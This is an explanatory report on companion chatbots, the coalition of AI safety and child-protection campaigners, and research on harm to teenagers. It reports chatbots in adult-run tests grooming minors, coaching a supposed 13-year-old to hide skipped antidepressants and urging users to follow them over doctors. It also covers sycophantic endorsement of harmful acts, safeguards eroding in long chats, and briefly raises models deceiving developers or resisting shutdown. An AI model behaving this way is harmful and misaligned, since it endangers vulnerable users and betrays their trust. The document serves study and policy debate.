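# Companion chatbots and the alliance between AI safety groups and child-protection groups

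## The groups involved and what divided them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people talk to as they might to a friend, confidant or partner. From 2024, when families began to sue over teenagers' deaths, these products brought together two kinds of American campaigners who had seldom shared a cause. AI safety groups worry most that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Child-protection groups, made up of parents, children's advocates and family-policy campaigners, worry about harm to minors. A third camp, the AI ethics critics, put AI's present harms first and had spent much of 2023 accusing the safety groups of drawing attention away from those harms.

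### What counts as a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also exempts video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

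California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads it to mean that, apart from the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's wording as slightly broader than that of a New York law from earlier in 2025, which also refers to a chatbot remembering the user and starting conversations unprompted.

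This breadth brings in two different kinds of product. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi sell customisable personas for friendship, romance or therapy. ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1119* (2026), counts them as possible companions too. Many such assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. They can also be highly sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering the user even when this is untruthful or bad for the user. The exemption for productivity bots covers only those with no other use, so it would not cover an assistant that a teenager asks for help with algebra and then talks to about loneliness. The committee cites figures from Minnesota's attorney general that roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots and 11% use them daily.

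The wording also had a political effect, because it made a rule about teenagers' companion chatbots binding on OpenAI and Google. Both companies train some of the most powerful AI models, and AI safety groups had been trying to regulate them for other reasons.

### Three camps and their money

The AI safety groups grew out of philosophical arguments about machines far more capable than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to two writers. Nick Bostrom argued that the difference between a benevolent outcome and a catastrophic one is so great that research on controlling such a machine has to come before anyone builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to be uncontrollable and to cause human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the older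 groups, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The safety groups wanted legislators to require safety tests before release, outside audits and a means of shutting down a dangerous model.

Most of the safety groups' money came from people who got rich in technology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, these donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The most influential were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, also fund much AI safety work.

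In 2023 and 2024, child-protection groups campaigned mainly about social media. Their main federal demand was the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Common Sense Media, the best known of these groups, rates films, games and apps for families and is funded by foundation grants, private gifts and fees from companies that license its ratings. Smaller groups such as ParentsTogether and Mothers Against Media Addiction organise parents. When child-protection groups began to worry about chatbots too, they carried over their demands from social media. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2025, including three parents, called for safety testing and possibly age assurance,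 which means estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. Safety testing was already the central demand of the AI safety groups.

AI ethics critics focus on the people automated systems already affect. Their best-known institutions are the AI Now Institute in New York and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, is a reply to the 2023 pause letter. It calls the harms of AI "real and present" and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. This focus on present harms put the critics closer to the parents than to the safety groups, although they wrote more about discrimination,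 labour and corporate power than about children.

### The quarrel over present and future harm

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the statement, which was more widely read, did not mention them.

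Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have been closing their data centres. Since they were not, they presumably thought the danger depended on some scientific advance that nobody could predict. Harm from existing AI did not depend on such an advance, and governments could act on it at once. The three writers then asked how confident people could be that they would handle future risks together if they would not do the hard work on present ones. They also suspected that the company heads who had signed were asking for rules that would entrench their own position.

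Others had made similar complaints about the pause letter in March. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In June, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and that it lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) answered the editorial and counted the journal among critics who want to set aside the question of extinction.

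These writers combined two claims that need separate evidence. One is that warnings of extinction distract the public, and the evidence so far counts against it. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised fear of catastrophe but did not change concern about present harms, which was higher throughout.

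The other claim is that institutions devote legislators' hours, grants and expert attention to future harms at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an experiment with headlines cannot settle this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, considered the political version of the claim and found it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That finding partly supports the safety groups, but even with steady attention overall, a particular bill could still offer nothing to people whom AI had already hurt.

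The charge of insularity has firmer support, at least as it applies to researchers. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Ethics researchers were almost as insular as safety researchers, which the critics of 2023 tended not to mention. Opponents of regulation made the same charge more crudely. The newsletter From the New World portrayed AI safety as a project of effective altruists and quoted an article reporting that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation (now Coefficient Giving). The newsletter is hostile to the movement, but its account of a few donors backing many groups matches the Inquirer's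 reporting.

### SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe

Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in California in 2024, gave the critics an example. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, test for dangerous capabilities and be able to shut a model down. The June 2024 version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most advanced models of the day used roughly a tenth of that computing power. The bill therefore covered no model known to exist at the time.

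The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by an AI system acting on its own in ways that would be serious crimes for a human. It also included other harms of comparable severity. This definition would not have covered a chatbot's part in the death of one child. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the extinction statement, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible. Calvin cited attacks on infrastructure and the design of bioweapons as more ordinary dangers.

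The list of supporters in the committee's analysis reflects this. Its 39 names include many AI safety organisations and small technology firms, a large union and a few community groups, but no parents' or child-protection group. By September the coalition had widened. The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto with a release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which lists ParentsTogether, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women among the supporters. But the dangers in the release were still weapons, power grids and the financial system.

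SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 15 (CalMatters, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data (The Decoder, *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*). Ethics critics could have made that second objection themselves. The industry's trade associations fought the bill so hard that adding provisions on children might not have saved it. But its sponsors had little to tell any legislator who asked which Californians AI was already hurting.

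### Why work on present harm could answer the charge

The doubt that Lazar and colleagues raised about society as a whole also applies to a single movement, because outsiders have little reason to trust a group that warns of future harm and ignores present harm. A safety group that helps pass a chatbot law to protect other people's children has done some of the work that Lazar and colleagues asked for. The work also answers the complaint that safety groups are insular, because it requires them to work with people who don't know the safety literature. Some safety researchers had argued from the start that the two concerns support each other. Brauner and Chan wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

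A problem for the alliance is that campaigning on companion chatbots is also good tactics for AI safety groups. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of them from that foundation, concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Given this research, a safety group would have reason to campaign on chatbots even if it did not care about teenagers. A child-protection group might likewise want the safety groups' money and technical expertise without sharing their fears.

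### Organisations between the camps

Encode is the hardest organisation to place because its record spans all three camps. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, while still at school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms, a classic subject for the ethics critics. In 2024 the group co-sponsored SB 1047, speaking for young people who would "inherit a world bearing the costs" of careless development. In 2025 it co-sponsored the successor bill on large AI developers, SB 53, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Common Sense Media among that bill's supporters. In 2026 Encode backed SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, and urged legislators to strengthen it. Its claim to speak for the young gives it a reason to work with each camp.

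The Center for Humane Technology came to the issue through social media. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded it in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando to campaign against platforms that compete for users' attention. In March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave a widely watched talk, "The AI Dilemma", which warned that AI companies were competing in the same way with a more dangerous technology. On this account, harm to lonely teenagers and uncontrolled AI models both result from companies releasing products faster than anyone can make them safe. An organisation that believes this does not have to choose between the two concerns, and it can explain to parents why uncontrolled models matter to them.

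Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor of SB 1047, belongs to none of the camps either. Its director, Teri Olle, blamed the veto on the power of a rich industry, a complaint that parents and ethics critics could also have made.

### Telling trust from issue-borrowing

Issue-borrowing means taking up another group's cause mainly because it helps one's own. Outsiders cannot see motives, but four signs in a group's conduct point towards trust:

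1. A group works for its partner's priority at a cost to itself. Signing a letter costs almost nothing. Giving up a clause in one's own bill, or angering a donor, costs a good deal.
2. Cooperation outlasts one campaign. Coalitions of the kind that formed behind SB 1047 can assemble for a single vote and then dissolve.
3. Partners know each other's aims and funding. A parent who lends a dead child's name to a bill ought to know if the organisation at the next microphone is chiefly worried about extinction, and who pays for it.
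4. The alliance holds when interests conflict, for instance when a company offers one partner what it wants on condition that the other's demand disappears.

Funding is weaker evidence of how the groups regard each other than open conflict is. A steady grant can keep two groups together for years without much trust between them, and a partner may know where the money comes from and accept it only because it has no other source. Open conflict is harder to fake because each group has to take a side publicly.

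## Harm to teenagers from companion chatbots

The groups that came together over companion chatbots were asking legislators to act on a harm that researchers had only begun to measure. The evidence gathered since 2025 consists of surveys, tests in which adults posed as teenagers, and studies of what teenagers and parents write online. It shows that some of these products were unsafe for children, but it does not show how many children they harmed. Some people in AI safety are also interested in the subject because they regard a flattering chatbot as an early, minor case of the fault they fear in much more powerful systems.

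### How many teenagers use them

Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. They surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 respondents came from a random-sample panel and 341 from a panel without random selection.

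The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also counted ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them in that way. The result surprised Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media. *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some respondents had confused companion use with ordinary use of ChatGPT, although the question explained the difference.

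A later survey gives reason to think so. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025 what they had ever used chatbots for. Only 16% said casual conversation, and 12% said emotional support or advice. Both figures are far below Robb and Mann's 72%, but Robb and Mann also found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. The surveys differ in what else they count as companionship. The share of teenagers who turn to a chatbot for emotional support is therefore closer to 12% than to 72%.

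Most of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey did not seem to be withdrawing from other people. Four in five spent more time with friends than with companions, 6% did the reverse, and 39% had used a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion. But 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and 33% had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. Common Sense Media, which published the survey, concluded that nobody under 18 should use these products. In the press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), it also said it was backing legislation to ban them for minors. The group was already campaigning when it published the survey, though it included many findings that do not support its case.

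### Tests by adults posing as teenagers

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes a test of Character.AI that the parents' group ran with Heat Initiative, another child-safety campaign. Adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten chatbots likely to appeal to someone that age, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 bots for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then dropped the bots that gave only perfunctory answers and talked to the remaining 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each.

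The researchers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, roughly one every five minutes. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as risks to mental health and 44 as racism or hate speech. One bot, playing a Star Wars character, told a supposed 13-year-old how to keep her parents from finding out that she was not taking her antidepressants.

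The rate of one harmful reply every five minutes is not a guide to what parents should expect, because the researchers filtered out the duller bots and raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. They also counted each harmful reply separately, so one long romantic scene could add many to the total. The stronger finding is that Character.AI's protections failed even though the company had been given the child's age twice, at registration and in the chat. It had announced new safety features for teenagers in December 2024 and March 2025. In November 2025, after the test, it began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18, so the figures apply to an earlier version of the product.

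Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) compared products more fairly in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, a clinical study published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. They tested 25 widely used chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. One investigator played a teenager in three situations (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use) and gave every chatbot the same prompts. Two paediatricians then scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

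| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | Companions | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a clinically appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Showed the highest level of empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for more urgent care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

These gaps are too large to attribute to chance, even with so few conversations. The result on empathy is the most surprising, since companion apps are marketed on their warmth. Only 7 of the 15 companions had a published policy on self-harm, compared with all 10 assistants. But Brewster and colleagues used simulated cases and a small sample of platforms. Brewster also told Science News, for *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, that the overall quality of the advice is hard to judge without a comparison with real clinicians.

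General assistants may also look better in such a test than they are in ordinary use, because teenagers in trouble do not always mention suicide or self-harm outright. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) published its own tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude, which used teenagers' accounts. It reported "missed breadcrumbs", meaning clear signs of a mental health crisis that the chatbots did not pick up. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the chatbots did better in brief exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly.

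All these tests also depend on an adult's idea of how a distressed teenager writes and what a safe answer would be. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbots' replies to realistic messages. They point out that the prompts in existing safety tests often sound as if adults wrote them, and that the tests usually count a refusal as safe. A refusal can discourage a teenager who was already reluctant to ask for help from asking again. The practitioners wanted chatbots to lead young people towards human help. A law or company policy that rewards refusal alone could make chatbots less likely to do this.

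### What teenagers and parents report

Three studies of posts on the discussion site Reddit give a closer view of teenagers' own experience. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for comfort or creative play. Some later described signs that psychologists look for in behavioural addictions, including withdrawal, relapse and a need for ever more use. They reported lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Those who cut back often did so after recognising the harm, returning to offline life or meeting new restrictions on the platform.

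The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". A second study from the same group, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), searched 260 forums and drew on 3,930 posts that a language model classified as likely to come from teenagers, though nobody verified the ages. These posts also describe dependence, along with finding comfort and recognition, exploring identity and rehearsing difficult conversations. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still wrote of guilt and grief.

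*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of the parents' posts and 6% of the teenagers'. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of the teenagers' posts and 5% of the parents'. Attachment and dependence came up as a risk at similar rates, in 19% of the teenagers' posts and 16% of the parents'.

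Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can notice. Parents can see how hours of late-night chatting affect a child's day, and a sexual message stands out when they read the log, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend gives them no such sign. This explanation fits the figures, although the sample of parents is small and the researchers used a language model to classify most of the posts. It also matters for what child-protection groups ask for, since many of them speak for parents. A filter can block a sexual reply, but it cannot detect that a teenager has come to rely on a chatbot through hundreds of harmless replies.

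### Deaths and the missing rate

Nobody has established a rate of suicide caused by chatbots. The lawsuits describe individual deaths, and the tests show that chatbots can respond dangerously to someone at risk, but neither shows how many such cases there are or what would have happened without the chatbot. If most teenagers have tried a companion, then many of those who die by suicide will have used one even if the products have no effect. To measure an effect, researchers would need to follow teenagers over time and compare users with similar teenagers who do not use chatbots. None of the studies described here did this.

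The same difficulty affects milder harms. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The survey does not show whether AI makes children lonelier or lonely children turn to AI. It covered every kind of AI use, including homework help and search summaries, so it is weak evidence about companion chatbots.

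There is even less research on remedies. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks, researchers had proposed safeguards but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. The evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. These gaps are a reason to doubt any promise that a particular safeguard will save a known number of lives, though they don't justify continuing to sell a product that discusses sex with 13-year-olds.

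### Why chatbots agree with their users

The link between teenagers' chatbots and wider AI safety starts with how companies train chatbots. After a model has learned to produce text, the company usually asks people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. It trains a second system, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot learns to give answers that people approve of. People often approve of helpful and accurate answers, but they also approve of answers that take their side.

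Training can turn even a slight preference of this kind among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>), where r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two answers' scores. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the agreeable one about 0.41 higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would, when fully trained, give the agreeable one about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, and companies can correct for the effect.

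Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the habit in 11 leading models. Their study, published in the journal Science, used 11,587 prompts of three kinds:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
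- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The study found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is an overall average, not a figure for harmful or deceptive behaviour alone, and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports it for the general advice and the Reddit posts. The models affirmed harmful acts in 47% of their replies to prompts about them, but that share is not a comparison with people.

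Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the one closest to real use, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants read replies to invented conflicts. Whether a reply sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference, nor did whether participants believed it came from a person or a machine. A notice saying "this is an AI" may therefore do little to reduce the effect of sycophancy. The participants were adults with an average age of 38, and nobody has shown that the effect is the same size in teenagers.

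Agreement may also keep people coming back. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and said they were more likely to use them again. Stated intentions may not predict months of use, however, and the experiments did not examine how companies train their products. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) draws an analogy with social media companies, which treat likes and viewing time as signs of value and tune their feeds to increase them. If chatbot companies treat return visits the same way, they will favour agreeable, relationship-like behaviour whether or not anyone decides to. The analogy is plausible, but it is not evidence of what any particular company has done.

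Long conversations can weaken the effect of a chatbot's safety training, because the chatbot bases each reply on the text so far, including role-play, confidences and earlier agreement. In tests of therapy chatbots, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants and gave them a personal plan for doing so. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. Many safety tests consist of only a few messages, so they may miss this problem in companion chatbots, whose appeal lies in long relationships. However, ParentsTogether Action sometimes encountered harmful behaviour on Character.AI within minutes.

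### A small failure of alignment?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have long expected problems from the gap between a goal and the measure used to approximate it. For example, a developer who wants a helpful system might train it to win approval and end up with one that wins approval but may not be helpful. Sycophancy closely matches this pattern and already occurs in ordinary products.

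A second parallel with AI safety concerns is that people may not notice a model's faults. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and the more critical models as equally objective. According to Stanford University, the models seldom told users outright that they were right and tended to endorse them in neutral, academic-sounding language. If people cannot see a fault, training a model on the answers they prefer will not remove it. Safety researchers fear the same difficulty with systems whose work is too complex for anyone to check, but here it arises in everyday personal advice, such as how to handle a quarrel with a girlfriend. The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is also relevant to AI safety, because a developer who tests a system briefly may not know how it behaves after days of work.

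Other worries about control do not apply to sycophantic chatbots. Catastrophic scenarios usually involve a system that pursues its own aims, deceives its developers and resists being switched off. A sycophantic chatbot gives in too easily, which is nearly the opposite problem. Sycophancy also seems much easier to treat. The Stanford team found that they could modify models to reduce it, and that even making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Few people would expect such a simple remedy to work on a system that is hiding its intentions.

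Much of the harm to teenagers has little to do with sycophancy. The largest category in the Character.AI test was sexual. Users write the characters on that platform, and a character written as a boyfriend is following its instructions when it behaves like one. The failure is letting a 13-year-old talk to it, which a company can address with age checks and content rules without solving any problem in alignment research.

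The hardest objection is that an agreeable companion may be doing what its maker wants. If a company tunes a product for engagement and gets it, the product is aligned with the company, and the conflict is between the company's interests and the child's. Some evidence supports this. When researchers using Character.AI took breaks, many bots sent messages urging them to return, and the platform didn't limit how long a child could talk. But Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem to solve in companion AI, and blamed the models' lack of any inner idea of truth (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). An executive has good reason to describe a profitable feature as a technical difficulty, but the training process described above would produce sycophancy even if the company didn't want it.

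Both explanations can be true of the same product, and they call for different remedies. Better training methods would help a company that is trying to make its chatbot less agreeable, but they wouldn't change the behavior of a company that already has such a method and doesn't use it because users would spend less time on the app. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need the company's records of what it measured, tried and rejected.

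## Arguments for and against joining the two causes

The simplest argument for joining the two causes is that one set of rules could serve both. Outsiders need a legal right to see what a chatbot company measured, tried and rejected, and AI safety groups campaigned for outside audits of the largest models in 2024, for reasons unrelated to children. Another argument is that the public already wants rules to protect children. Opponents of joining the causes include some people who want strict rules on advanced AI and some who want very few rules.

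### One set of rules for two problems

In late 2025, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argued for joining the two causes, drawing largely on two people who work on child safety. One of them, Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compares chatbots with car seats for children. Manufacturers have to test a new car seat, and nobody can use it if it fails to hold the child. Weiss wants AI companies to show that their products are safe before children use them, and thinks that testing for any harm a product can do would protect many people besides children. Transformer extends the point to models that could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

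The comparison with crash testing is most convincing on the burden of proof, because sellers must show that a product is safe before any child is hurt. It is less convincing on the test itself. Engineers can agree on what a crash is and how much force a child's body can bear, but researchers have not agreed on what a safe reply to a distressed teenager looks like. Tests for loss of control over AI are even harder to design.

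Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, distinguishes between regulating harms and regulating the process that leads to them. She prefers the second approach, known as safety by design, because it can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. It would also protect adults, who are just as open to flattery and persuasion. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic models swayed adults, support that last point. Livingstone sees "something mad" in teaching children instead to distrust systems they will probably use for decades.

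The two causes overlap mainly in legal powers. One law can require testing before release, but the tests themselves would differ. A tester of companion chatbots might spend hours posing as a lonely 14-year-old, while a tester checking whether a model helps with weapons needs to know biology, and a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other. An auditor's right to see internal records is useful for both causes. Harm to children happens often enough for incident reports to show a pattern, whereas a report about catastrophic risk is useful only if the company recognises a near miss. Liability has the clearest limit. A family can sue after a death, and the damages may change how a company behaves, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than it owned.

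*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, argues for campaigning first on harms closer to people's own lives. It concedes that its least proven claim is that the remedies for these harms and for extinction risk overlap. Its main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. After Molly Russell's death, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had recommended to her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The law that followed covered far more than Instagram, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

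That history is weak evidence that a law on companion chatbots would expand into one on catastrophic risk. The child-safety law has expanded, but to cover more kinds of online content and services, while Britain's separate AI bill has stalled.

### What the polls asked

The most quoted polling figure in this debate is that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children ahead of growth in the technology industry. It comes from a September 2025 survey of 2,000 voting-age Americans by the polling company YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. According to the institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, respondents chose whether Congress should prioritize passing guardrails to protect children from "AI-related harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation ..." or preventing states from passing AI laws that could "burden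 tech companies and slow industry growth". Among Trump voters, 89% chose the guardrails, as did 95% of Harris voters.

The alternative to protecting children was therefore blocking state laws, a narrower and less attractive option than growth. Writing about the result in the Deseret News (2025), the institute's researchers shortened that option to fostering the industry's growth, and Transformer described it in much the same way. Someone who valued growth but thought states should make their own laws had no good way to answer. The question also didn't cover what respondents would give up to protect children. Its wording explains part of the lopsided result. Michael Toscano, who directs the institute's work on technology, could not recall another poll so tilted in one direction, according to Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, which reprints a National Review article.

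However, a differently worded question produced a similar result. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, published during the 2025 campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws, reports that 86% of voters preferred an approach focused on protecting children and teenagers from dangers online. Only 7% preferred one that generally avoided regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. The preference is real, even if the 90% figure overstates how much people would sacrifice for it.

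Public support for AI rules extends beyond protecting children. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 90% of respondents also agreed that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for patients and clients, which would cover adults too. Point of View cites a Gallup poll from the same month in which 80% of Americans put AI safety first even if it slowed innovation.

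But parents also strongly support measures that would do nothing about catastrophic risk. In the National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026), 85% wanted the law to make chatbots alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour, 84% wanted a right to limit the topics a chatbot can discuss with their child, and 79% wanted minors to need a parent's permission to use one. A legislature could enact all three measures without requiring any testing before release.

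### The danger of a narrow fix

In *AI & Child Safety*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, says he thinks legislators will probably waste public anger about child safety on age gates and special modes for children. He regards this as the main danger, though he does not object to using that anger. He made the argument soon after a family sued over a suicide allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

The first step in the argument is that children get around age gates. They lie about their age, open new accounts or pester their parents for an adult one. Some move to less careful services, as happened when Louisiana restricted access to pornography. Downloads of VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose sharply when Britain began enforcing its Online Safety Act. Stricter checks intrude on everyone's privacy and turn people against a law they used to support.

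A weak rule also shifts blame away from the company. Once a legislature has approved an age gate, a company whose chatbot harms a child can reply that its system worked and that the child, the parents or the school broke the rules. Companies therefore have reason to favour such laws. OpenAI had already introduced parental controls and announced plans to detect users' ages, and Leicht suspected that the company was lobbying for legislation along the same lines.

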